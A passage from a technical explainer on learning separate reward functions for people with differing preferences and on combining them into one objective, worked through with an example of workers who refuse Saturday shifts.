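If the firm's workers really want different things, it needs more than one reward function. It could fit one to each worker, one to each type of worker, or a shared function with a personal adjustment for each worker. The right design depends mostly on how many choices each worker has made and whether the workers fall into distinct groups.

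### One model per person

Fitting every worker separately requires no assumption about what workers have in common, and nobody's commitment can distort anyone else's estimate. It suits a firm with long records and varied offers. The £20 price of a Saturday, estimated from one worker's 100 weeks of choices, had a margin of error of about £6. Ten weeks, with the premium in five of them, would be far too few. This worker would have a 53 percent chance of taking no Saturdays in the five weeks without a premium, and the best-fitting weights would then be infinite.

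A new employee has no record, so fitting each person separately gives no predictions for them. The other designs fill such gaps with information from colleagues, which helps only if the colleagues are similar in the relevant way.

### A fixed number of types

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that there are K types, each with its own reward weights, and that the observer doesn't know which type produced which record. If type k accounts for a share ρ_k of the records and its weights w_k lead to the policy π_k, the likelihood of all the records together is

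L = Π_i Σ_k ρ_k Π_t π_k(a_it | s_it)

where i runs over the records and t over the choices within a record. Maximising this directly is awkward because every type's weights affect the fit to every record. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for data with missing labels, which alternates between two easier steps.

The expectation step holds the weights fixed and uses Bayes' rule to compute z_ik, the probability that record i came from type k:

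z_ik = ρ_k Π_t π_k(a_it | s_it) / Σ_j ρ_j Π_t π_j(a_it | s_it)

The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and refits the types to the N records:

ρ_k = (1/N) Σ_i z_ik
w_k = the weights w that maximise Σ_i z_ik Σ_t log π_w(a_it | s_it)

The last line is ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL, except that each record counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the type. The program starts from random weights and repeats the two steps.

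Suppose that two types are equally common, and that at the current premium the first takes Saturday with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. The first type would refuse three Saturdays out of three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 and the second with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so a worker who does this belongs to the second type with probability 0.729 / 0.737, or 0.99. For a worker who took Saturday in two weeks out of three, the likelihoods are 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009, so the probability of the first type is 0.93. After a single refusal, the probability of the second type is only 0.82.

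Now suppose that 60 workers refused all three Saturdays and 40 took two of the three. After one maximisation step, the first type has a share of 38 percent and a 0.66 probability of taking Saturday, while the second has a share of 62 percent and a probability of 0.03. Over further rounds the second type's probability approaches zero, so its weight on Saturday goes to minus infinity, as it did for the single worker who refused every offer.

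The firm has to decide what counts as a record. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues group journeys rather than people, because a driver might go carefully to the store one day and rush to work the next. If the firm treats each weekly choice as a separate record, three refusals by one worker each give the second type a probability of 0.82, and are never combined to give 0.99. If it treats a worker's whole history as one record, it assumes that the worker never changes, which is wrong for the painter who made a commitment after week 20. Some records also fit more than one type. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) studies this case, which would arise at the firm whenever the Saturday premium was so low that hardly anyone wanted it.

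For a new person, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the probability of each type from whatever the person has done so far. They then average the types' reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, and choose the policy that is best for the average. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about one person, but the average depends on how large the weights are, and people's choices may not determine that. Suppose w_pay is 0.1 for everyone, and w_sat is 0 for half of the firm and −30 for the other half, who always refuse. A newcomer with no record gets an average w_sat of −15 and a price of £150. If the software had stopped at −60 for the workers who always refuse, the newcomer's price would be £300.

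EM can also settle on a poor grouping. If both types start with the same weights, every record is split between them in the same proportions, and the program returns the pooled fit twice. Random starting weights avoid this but don't guarantee a good grouping. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) instead starts from groups of demonstrations with similar features.

### An unknown number of types

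The number of types is usually unknown. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let it vary by using a Dirichlet process mixture, a model that always leaves room for one more type. Each record joins a type with these odds:

existing type k: n_k × P(record | reward function of type k)
new type: α × P(record | a reward function drawn from the prior)

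Here n_k is the number of other records in type k, and the setting α controls how readily the model creates types. The program moves records between types, adjusts each type's reward function, and repeats. It returns many plausible groupings, so the firm could see whether a worker's type was uncertain.

Choi and Kim compared methods on a simulated three-lane road with three drivers who had different reward functions. They measured how much value each driver would lose, by the driver's own reward function, if the program drove according to the one it had learned. The average loss was 0.35 with the Dirichlet process and 0.52 with a separate Bayesian fit for every journey. EM had the highest loss, 4.53, although they had given it the correct number of types. It formed only 2.2 groups on average, so in many runs it must have given one reward function to drivers with different aims. When they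 allowed it up to six types, it used about three and the loss fell to 0.89.

A bad grouping can therefore be worse than no grouping. A firm that uses EM should allow more types than it expects to find, try several starting points and compare the result with separate fits. In a simpler grid test, grouping had little advantage over separate fits when there were few journeys per driver, because the methods couldn't reliably sort drivers into the right groups.

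The Dirichlet process can overlook small minorities, because it gives a new worker a higher prior probability of belonging to a larger type. Suppose that 99 workers belong to a type that refuses a £20 premium 12 percent of the time, α is 1, and any probability of refusal is equally likely for a new type. A hundredth worker who never works on Saturday has a 19 percent chance of getting a separate type after two refusals, 59 percent after three, and over 98 percent after five. With a short record, the model treats this worker as a pay-driven colleague who has refused a few times by chance. A higher α would help, but it would also create more types that don't match any real group of workers.

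A fixed number of types causes a similar problem. If K is 2 and the firm has two large groups, the model has to assign a few people with a different commitment to one of those groups, no matter how many choices they have made.

### A spread of people around an average

Types suit people who differ sharply. If workers' prices for a Saturday range smoothly from £10 to £90, any division into types is arbitrary, and it makes more sense to estimate the whole distribution. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by assuming that each person's weights come from a population distribution, often a bell curve with mean m and spread Σ:

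L = Π_i ∫ N(w; m, Σ) Π_t π_w(a_it | s_it) dw

Economists call a choice model of this form a mixed logit. In IRL, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis, 2011) proposed priors that express how closely related different experts' goals are. Each expert still gets a separate reward function, but the prior lets data from one expert affect the estimates for the others.

This pulls each person's estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when the person has made few choices. Suppose that prices in the firm average £50 with a standard deviation of £20, and one worker's own choices point to £20. The model would estimate this worker's price at £50 before any choices, about £26 after ten weeks and about £21 after 100 weeks. For ordinary differences in taste, this usually improves the estimates, because an extreme estimate from a short record is often partly due to luck.

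The model goes wrong for someone with an absolute commitment. Suppose that premiums have never exceeded £60 and one worker has refused them all. If choices contain little noise, the model places this worker's price above £60 and uses the bell curve to estimate how far above. Its average estimate is £73, and it predicts a 98 percent chance that the worker would accept £100. This prediction is based almost entirely on colleagues who do have a price.

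The firm could combine two of the designs, with a bell curve for people who will work on Saturday if the pay is good enough and a separate type for people who never will. The worker who refused everything up to £60 would then have some probability of belonging to each group, and an offer of £100 would be a good test of which.

### A shared reward with personal parts

People may also agree about most of a task and differ in how they like to do it. A natural model is

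R_i(s, a) = R_shared(s, a) + R_personal,i(s, a)

where every person has a different second term. The shared part can then draw on everybody's choices, and a program can use it for a newcomer straight away.

Choices only give information about the sum of the shared and personal parts. Adding an amount to the shared part and subtracting it from every personal part changes no one's behaviour, so the researcher needs a rule for dividing the total. The usual rule is to keep the personal parts small. Suppose w_sat is 0 for sixty workers and −30 for the other forty. Minimising the squares of the personal parts gives a shared weight of −12, which no worker has. Minimising their absolute sizes gives a shared weight of 0, which is the majority's weight. Neither shared weight represents something that all hundred workers want.

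Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) use a rule of this kind in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*. They train one neural network for the task reward and another for each strategy, with a penalty on the output of the strategy networks. In one simulation, 20 strategies for balancing a pendulum on a cart differed mainly in which way the pendulum leaned. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a single reward function fitted to all the strategies. For a simulated robot that either hopped or crawled, the correlations were 0.943 for the learned task reward and 0.89 for the single reward function.

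The strategy rewards improved too. On the pendulum, their average correlation with the true preferences was 0.78, against 0.64 when the researchers fitted each strategy separately, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The method also worked with people. Ten students guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes, and the robot then learned to hit 83 percent of the balls fed to it. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 percent.

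In all these tests, Chen and colleagues told the program which strategy each demonstration used and told the students which stroke to play. The results therefore show that the method can separate known styles, but not that it can discover which person has which style. The researchers also assume that people care more about the task than about their style. A worker who refuses to work on Saturday because it is holy has the opposite priority, and a penalty on the personal part of the reward would make the refusal look weaker than it is.

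Chang and colleagues use a related method called GRID for the drivers who preferred different lanes. It trains a shared network and a personal network whose outputs add up to each driver's reward. One part of the training objective favours a shared reward larger than the personal one, and another requires the total reward to carry enough information to identify the driver. They also make the personal network much smaller, so that it can't easily represent the whole reward by itself.

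A program trained only on the shared reward survived 37.9 steps on the highway, longer than either the pooled fit or the drivers it learned from. It spent 19 to 30 percent of its time in each of the four lanes, so it mostly hadn't picked up the drivers' lane preferences. But GRID received each driver's reward function as an input, whereas the pooled method had to infer a reward from driving. The comparison therefore overstates how well GRID would do with real people, whose rewards a researcher would have to infer first. Chang and colleagues leave the problem of inferring both the shared and personal parts from behaviour to future work.

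The simplest test of GRID shows how much the division between shared and personal parts depends on the method's design. The three reward functions were cos x + x, cos x and cos x − x, and GRID correctly found cos x as the shared part. A shared part of cos x + x would have fitted equally well, with personal parts of 0, −x and −2x. When the researchers enlarged the personal network and removed the term that favours the shared reward, the shared part fell to zero. When they restored the term but kept the larger network, the shared and personal parts each contained some of the cosine.

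Moving a constant from the shared part to the personal parts leaves each person's total reward unchanged, but a program that uses only the shared part may then lose reward at every step and so do better by crashing early. Chang and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the shared reward to lie between −1 and 1.

### When several choosers help to identify a shared reward

If people share a reward function, observing several of them can settle questions that one person's choices leave open, but only if they face different circumstances. Observing a hundred workers with the same job and the same patience makes the estimates more precise, but it can't show whether a worker dislikes Saturdays or dislikes being tired.

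Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for two people. For a single Boltzmann chooser, every assignment of values v(s) to states implies one reward function that fits the behaviour. Two people who share a reward must therefore satisfy

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

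for every state and action. These are linear equations in the two sets of values. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to the reward changes nothing. Rolland and colleagues prove that the choices identify the reward up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. A researcher can check this before collecting any choices, since the coefficients depend only on the transition probabilities and discount factors.

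In the job where a Saturday shift always leaves the worker tired, a dislike of Saturdays can be distinguished from a dislike of tiredness by adding one worker from a second job, whose shorter Saturday shift tires nobody. The two states, rested and tired, and the two actions give four equations, and three of these are independent, which is the number required. One worker from each job is therefore enough, as long as both have the same reward function.

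If the workers don't share the same dislikes, the method can give a confident wrong answer. Suppose the worker in the tiring job dislikes only tiredness and the other dislikes only Saturdays. Because the two dislikes can look identical in the tiring job, a shared dislike of Saturdays may fit both workers' choices perfectly, leading the observer to conclude wrongly that the first worker dislikes Saturdays. Observing the same worker in both jobs would be safer, as long as the worker's commitments didn't change in between.

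Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward function is never identifiable, however many people are observed, when some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. Suppose the state includes the weather, which nobody's choices affect. A worker might enjoy sunny weeks more than wet ones, but that adds the same amount to the reward for both shifts, so it never affects a choice.

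Predicting behaviour may not require identifying the reward. In a simulated grid where wind pushed the walker about, the choices of four experts facing different winds were enough to predict the best behaviour under a new wind, although they never identified the reward. Restricting the reward to known features can make it easier to identify. In a model of a company's investment decisions with 400 states, the choices of two experts were far from enough to identify an arbitrary reward function, but they exactly identified one made from three known features. The same kind of restriction helps the firm's model, whose only features are pay and Saturday, if those are the only things that matter.

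### Adapting to a new person from a few comparisons

Several recent methods learn from a large group first and then adjust quickly to each newcomer. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few reward functions that everyone has in common:

R_i = w_i1 B₁ + w_i2 B₂ + … + w_iK B_K

A program learns the functions B₁ to B_K once, from many people's comparisons. For each new person, it then has to fit only K weights. Unlike in a model with types, a person's reward function can be any mixture of these shared functions. Freedman cites a 2025 result by Shenfeld and others that ten comparisons can be enough to fit the weights.

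In Freedman's test, simulated people from three centuries put different weights on six moral values, such as care and authority. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted rewards ranked 86 to 91 percent of new pairs of answers correctly. This was a favourable test because the program already knew the functions for the six values, and every simulated person's reward was a combination of them. If the functions were instead learned from a group in which nobody cared about Saturdays, there might be no combination of them that represented a newcomer who kept the day holy, and further comparisons wouldn't solve that.

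Freedman also penalises large weights, so for someone who refuses every Saturday, the size of the fitted weight would again depend on the penalty.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, avoid refitting by giving a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, a few of a person's comparisons as input and having it predict the next one. They tested it on 42 people who chose between pairs of snacks. For people unlike those in the training data, accuracy was 58.1 percent after four comparisons and 63.1 percent after sixteen, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the model also received how long each choice took, accuracy rose to 60.5 and 70.5 percent.

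Response times help because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that adapting to unfamiliar people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that averages a person's choices and applies one fixed linear formula to the result. Ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting can recover the weights in a Boltzmann model with linear features from enough varied choices, so the obstacle is the transformer's fixed formula, not a lack of information in the choices.

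Response times might also help detect commitments. Someone who dislikes Saturdays as much as losing £80 should hesitate most when the premium is near £80, while someone who follows a rule might refuse £20 and £200 equally fast. The snack experiment didn't test this, and a quick refusal could also come from habit.

For chatbots, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models in which the share of each type depends on the question x:

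P(a preferred to b | x) = Σ_k P(k | x) / ( 1 + exp(−(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b))) )

A second stage adjusts these shares using a description of what the user wants. With 50 examples for each of nine criteria, such as clarity and humour, the model predicted 82 percent of preferences in one data set, compared with 66 percent for a single reward function. On another data set, accuracy rose only from 76 to 78 percent.

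Shen and colleagues call the components subpopulations, but they built the comparisons by scoring the same answers on different criteria. The test therefore shows that a mixture can separate criteria, not that it can find groups of people. The formula also treats each comparison separately, so it can't use the fact that the same person made several of them. Still, the second stage suggests an easy way to adapt to a worker. A statement like "I keep Saturday free for religious reasons" may be more informative than a handful of refusals, as long as the firm checks it against later choices.

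### Checking whether the types are real

A single reward function can sometimes explain varied behaviour. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, simulated a walker who could go up or down at each of five steps and reach the goal equally efficiently either way. Grouping the walks by route could produce many types, although every walk served the same goal. Their method recovered one reward function, which also gave high ratings to some good routes that the method had not found during training. Closing a path would help to distinguish this case from the park with cyclists and horse riders, because a walker who only wants to arrive won't mind taking another route, but a cyclist will mind having to use the horse path.

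Researchers can also check a method by simulating people whose types they have chosen, hiding the types from the program and seeing whether it recovers them. Nowak (2026) did this in *AllotNet* for a model of how people think aid agencies should choose whom to help first. The model combines eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria, in proportions that depend on information about the participant. Nowak trained it on 104 million simulated responses.

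The model ranked the criteria in the right order but only partly recovered the groups. Its adjusted Rand index was 0.671, where 1 means a perfect grouping and 0 means no better than chance. With two equal groups, putting about 9 percent of people in the wrong one would give the same score.

Even the best possible method can get an imperfect score when each worker makes only a few choices. Suppose the firm knew the exact probabilities of its two types, 0.8 and 0.1, and assigned each worker to the likelier type after three choices. It would still misplace about 7 percent of them, for an index of about 0.75. No method could do better without more choices or other information about the workers. An average ranking of criteria can therefore be reliable even when the assignment of individuals isn't.

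Nowak has not yet trained AllotNet on real data. The planned study will collect several thousand comparisons from each part of its sample, far fewer than in the simulation. Nowak cites a rule of thumb that a neural choice model needs at least 50 observations per weight. By that rule, one small component of AllotNet, with 2,353 weights, would alone need about 118,000 observations. The study will therefore compare AllotNet with a hierarchical Bayesian mixed logit, the established model for small samples.

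Before trusting any types, the firm could run a similar check by simulating a hundred workers with the same premiums and number of weeks as in its log, first with two planted types and then with none. If the program finds two convincing types even when the simulated workers are all alike, the types it finds in the real log are weak evidence of different commitments. The simulation should also include workers who break the model's assumptions, such as one who makes a commitment halfway through the year or one who refuses every Saturday except in an emergency. Otherwise it would test only whether the software works when those assumptions are true.

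## Combining different reward functions into one objective

A firm that has fitted a separate reward function to each worker may never need to combine them. If every worker has a personal scheduling assistant, each assistant can choose shifts using that worker's function alone. As long as there is enough work on both days, the painter can keep Saturdays free and the colleague who is saving for a house can work them, without anyone having to weigh one worker's preferences against the other's.

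Russell similarly wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that people who ask whose values he wants to put into machines misunderstand him, because he doesn't want to install any value system. His approach could require billions of separate models, which he considers feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles.

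Separate models don't prevent conflicts between people. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of Russell's book, reports his view that an assistant loyal only to its owner would probably harm others on the owner's behalf, if only by exploiting loopholes in the law. He proposes a machine that takes everyone's preferences into account, but concedes that we would need to understand much better how to compare them. He told Gardels that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would follow one group's values whenever its action affected only that group. When an action affects groups with conflicting preferences, someone has to make a trade-off, whether an AI system, the United Nations or God.

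Suppose a firm has ninety workers who choose by pay alone and ten who never work on Saturday. Once a year all hundred have to come in together to count the stock, either on a Saturday for £20 extra each or on a Wednesday for no extra pay. Separate reward functions predict which day each worker would prefer, but the firm still has to pick one day for everyone.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding people's utilities together is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets it out for machines, it has four conditions:

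- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function can represent them, even when outcomes are uncertain.
- The machine's preferences obey the same axioms.
- Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely things are.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the machine prefers x to y.

The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

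U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w_nU_n(x)

The weights are fixed numbers that don't depend on the outcome x.

Other formulas fail, as the example of a machine that scores each outcome by the lowest utility any worker gets from it shows. Suppose outcome A gives one worker 1 and the other 0, outcome B does the reverse, and outcome C gives each of them 0.4. Both workers prefer a coin toss between A and B to C, since the toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5. But the machine scores A and B at 0, so it scores the toss at 0 and chooses C, which both workers like less. It could avoid this by calculating each worker's expected utility before taking the lowest, but it would then break the axioms, because it would score the toss at 0.5, higher than either of its possible results.

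The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a risk-neutral person with an equal chance of being any member of the group would want to maximize average utility.

People with commitments may not meet the first condition. A worker who wouldn't accept even a tiny risk of Saturday work for any amount of money has no ordinary utility function, and neither does one whose options are on a par. The shared beliefs condition can also fail, for example when some workers think that accepting one Saturday puts them on the list for every Saturday. The theorem is still a good reason to take weighted sums seriously for people who meet its conditions, but a firm that wants to use a weighted sum has to find the weights.

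### Why choices do not supply the weights

Reward functions inferred from different people can't be added up directly, because their sizes aren't comparable. Fitting a model to a person's choices recovers only the product of the consistency parameter β and the reward, so the choices determine the reward only up to scale.

Suppose one worker picks plan A over plan B 99 percent of the time, and two others each pick B 80 percent of the time. With β set to 1 for everyone, the fitted difference in reward is the log-odds of the choice. For the first worker this is log(0.99 / 0.01), or 4.6, in favour of A, and for each of the others it is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.4, in favour of B. Summing the rewards favours A by 4.6 to 2.8, even though the workers pick B 54 percent of the time on average.

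Neither result shows which plan would do the three workers more good. The first worker may care a lot about A, or may be careful with forms. If this worker's β is 3 and the others' is 1, the first worker's true difference is only 1.5, and the sum favours B.

In pooled data, these three workers look the same as three identical workers who each choose A 46 percent of the time. But if β is 1 for everyone, the average reward favours A in the first group and B in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to identify how common each type is, under mild assumptions about the structure of people's rewards. A researcher could then maximise the average reward or any other measure of welfare, but this still relies on a model of how reliably people choose.

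Money can serve as a common unit because prices, such as the price a worker puts on a Saturday, don't depend on β. But a pound usually matters more to a poor worker than to a rich one, so adding up prices gives richer workers extra influence.

Prices also fail for the ten workers who never work on Saturday. Holding the stocktake on a Saturday is worth £20 to each of the other ninety, or £1,800 in total. If the fitted price of a Saturday is £150 for each of the ten, they lose a net £130 each, or £1,300, and the total is higher for Saturday. If the fitted price is £300, they lose £2,800 and the total is higher for Wednesday. When the firm has never offered more than £60 extra, both prices fit the refusals almost perfectly, so the date depends on when the software stopped fitting. If it never stopped, the price would keep rising, and a single worker with an absolute commitment would outweigh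 any benefit to any number of colleagues.

### What other rules do to a committed minority

The obvious fix is to put everyone's rewards on the same scale before adding them, for example by giving each person's best option 1 and worst option 0, so that nobody has unlimited influence. With only two dates, the sum then becomes a majority vote, which Saturday wins by 90 to 10 because a refusal on religious grounds counts as much as a colleague's wish for £20.

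Rescaling also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the firm adds an all-night stocktake on a Monday, which every worker dislikes as much as losing £180. For the ninety, Saturday is still worth 1 and the stocktake is worth 0, but Wednesday rises to 0.9. The ten rank Saturday below the stocktake, so they still give Wednesday 1 and Saturday 0. The total is 91 for Wednesday and 90 for Saturday. Adding an option that nobody would choose has changed the date, although no worker feels differently about Saturday or Wednesday.

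**Helping the worst-off.** Another approach is to choose whatever is best for the person or group that does worst. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions this for judgments of harm, where a developer might give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Under this rule, the stocktake would be on Wednesday, since missing out on £20 is a smaller loss than breaking a commitment. The rule protects minorities well, but it lets one person decide for everyone. It also requires comparing how badly off different people are, which choices don't reveal either. If another worker has promised to spend every Wednesday with a sick parent, each date breaks somebody's commitment, and the fitted penalties for breaking the two commitments would again depend on the software.

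A milder version multiplies people's utilities together, which economists call Nash welfare. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product favours the first option, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. An advantage of multiplying is that rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the ranking, since doubling them doubles the product for every option. But multiplying needs a zero point for each person, which choices don't determine either. If working on Saturday counts as zero for the ten, the product for Saturday is zero and they have a veto, but they may not have one if losing the job counts as zero instead.

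**Voting with personal models.** A program can avoid comparing the sizes of different people's rewards by letting each person's reward function vote. In 2018, Noothigattu and others proposed such a system for driverless cars, based on the answers of 1.3 million people to the Moral Machine website, which asks whom a car should spare in a crash. Freedman uses a jury made up of the reward functions fitted to simulated people from three centuries. A language model produces several answers to a question, each juror's function ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Multiplying all of a juror's rewards by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so a person gets no extra votes by choosing carefully or by putting an enormous weight on one feature.

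The result can depend on the voting rule. Freedman compared four rules: counting first choices, instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices), Borda, and Copeland's rule, which counts how many others each answer beats by majority. Juries of thirty from a single century usually picked the same answer under all four rules, in seven cases out of nine. When jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one question out of three. On gender equality and marriage, the two rules based on first choices usually picked one answer, and Borda and Copeland picked another. Three questions are too few to show how often this happens, but the disagreement arose where the jurors' values differed most.

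Voting is easy to inspect because the firm can publish the ballots and the rule, but it does not help a minority that is always outvoted. With two dates, all four rules would put the stocktake on Saturday every year.

**Nash learning.** A program can also work with the percentages of people who prefer one option to another, without fitting any reward function. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and others proposed, the program looks for a policy that does as well as possible against whichever rival policy is hardest to beat:

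π* = the policy π that maximises min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers an option drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This probability defines a two-player game in which each player picks a policy and tries to maximize the chance that its option is preferred. In practice, the program approaches the game's solution by playing against its own earlier versions.

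If one option beats every other by majority, the policy always chooses it. When majorities form a cycle, it chooses among the options in the cycle at random. For the three equal groups that ranked A, B and C in rotation, it would pick each shift a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a reward function would have to break the cycle somewhere. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't affect the result, although adding near-copies can.

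Nash learning can be worse than the pooled fit for a committed minority. In the survey of three shifts, the pooled fit ranked the better-paid Wednesday shift first. Nash learning would always choose the Saturday shift, because 55 percent of the workers preferred it to each of the other shifts.

**Using only the shared part.** If the firm has split each reward function into a shared part and a personal part, the program could maximise only the shared part. This worked well for the simulated drivers, who all wanted to avoid crashing and could drive in any lane. It is a bad idea for the stocktake, because all hundred workers like being paid but only ten have a commitment about Saturdays, so the shared part may include the pay and leave out the commitment. The program would then choose Saturday, with no record that anyone minded. The method is safe only for decisions that don't affect people's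 personal parts, and the program has to check those parts to identify such decisions.

The firm could instead treat some commitments as limits on what the program may do, and maximise a sum of the reward functions within those limits. In one example from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders get a veto. A limit has no weight, so the scale problem doesn't arise for the commitments it covers. A limit can also be set for each person separately. The firm could hold the stocktake on Saturday and excuse the ten, and the other ninety would each count about 11 percent more stock.

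Someone has to decide which commitments qualify for a veto. Russell told Gardels that if a religious belief requires killing you, your right to life outweighs the belief every time, so no deeply held belief can have unlimited weight. A limit that keeps Saturdays free is much less demanding, but two limits can still conflict, as with the worker who has promised every Wednesday to a parent. The firm would also need evidence of a commitment before granting a veto.

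### How much welfare a method can lose

Comparisons don't reveal average utility exactly, so a method that relies on them can fall short of the best achievable average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this shortfall by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest average, and a distortion of 2 means it could achieve as little as half of it.

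They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that everyone makes Boltzmann choices with the same β, and that the number of people who answer is unlimited. Under these assumptions, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning achieves this bound, which is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10. The usual method for training chatbots fits one reward function to everyone and then maximises it. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the bound. The proven upper limit on its distortion grows with the square of β.

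The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because noise in their choices helps us infer how much they care. When choices are noisy, a worker who barely prefers A will pick it a little over half the time, while one who strongly prefers A will pick it nearly always. If both always pick the option they prefer, their answers are identical and we can't tell whose preference is stronger.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short version of the proof for Nash learning. Let u be a person's utility for the learned choice and v the same person's utility for the best choice. The person's margin, meaning the probability of preferring the learned choice minus the probability of preferring the best one, obeys

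margin ≤ 2β( u/4 − ℓv ), where ℓ = ( 1/(1 + e^(−β)) − ½ ) / β

The bound follows from drawing straight lines above and below the curved Boltzmann formula. Nash learning loses to no alternative on average, so its average margin against the best choice is at least zero. Averaging both sides then shows that the average of u is at least 4ℓ times the average of v, which gives the bound of 1/(4ℓ).

Chatbot developers usually also require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this restriction, relative to the best policy that is equally close. The usual method's worst case becomes much worse. It can grow exponentially with β, and if the two responses in each comparison aren't drawn independently, it may have no limit for a given β. Collecting more comparisons per person doesn't improve the bound for either method,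 because both count how often each option wins and ignore which comparisons came from the same person.

These are worst cases, built from populations that researchers chose to be difficult, so ordinary losses may be much smaller. A more serious problem for the firm is that distortion can be low even when the choice ignores a minority. In the stocktake with three options, if the rescaled numbers are the workers' true utilities, Saturday has an average utility of 0.90 and Wednesday has 0.91. Choosing Saturday therefore gives a ratio of only 1.01, even though the ten workers get a utility of 0. Because every utility is limited to between 0 and 1, a broken commitment can count for at most ten times as much as the £20 does for a colleague.

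Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups. Their method can give people different answers depending on which groups they belong to, and the bound then holds for every named group at once, compared with the best single choice for that group. In their simplest example, two equally common types of people each get 1 from their own favourite and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, while serving each type separately averages 1. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, as with workers who all want Saturdays free, the group's distortion approaches 1.

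They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison from each person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93 percent of what its best single choice would have given it, rather than about 78 percent.

The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. For the same accuracy, the whole sample must be about ten times as large for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population as for one that makes up 10 percent. The method works by giving people different things, so it would help with individual shifts but not with a stocktake that everyone must attend together.

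### Agreeing on norms instead

These rules all aim to satisfy the workers' preferences and differ only in how they combine them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the target should instead be norms that people have agreed on. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that people will keep holding different but reasonable beliefs about value, so designers should look for principles that those people can accept as fair. He objects that maximising preference satisfaction ignores how benefits are distributed. He also cites the impossibility theorems of Kenneth Arrow and others, which show that every consistent way of building a group ranking from individual rankings breaks at least one mild condition.

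Fair principles can come from what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. At the firm, everyone might accept that nobody has to work on a day they keep holy. One worker accepts it out of faith, another because they may want the same protection for a different day, and the manager because giving people the day off is cheaper than replacing those who resign.

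Another source is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks people in this position might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and might give priority to the worst-off. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to support an equally weighted sum. The two differ mainly in how people respond to risk. If the average is high enough, a risk-neutral person accepts a 10 percent chance of being one of the committed workers in return for a 90 percent chance of £20, but someone who fears the worst outcome does not.

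*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes a similar view and adds practical reasons. Few developers have an incentive to build a machine that serves all humanity impartially, but many would benefit from rules that prevent conflict. A program also has much less to learn if it must obey a limited set of norms than if it must infer everybody's preferences. This approach still uses people's choices as evidence of what they care about. The firm could learn from the log that ten workers refuse every premium, and the negotiators would then know what they need to discuss.

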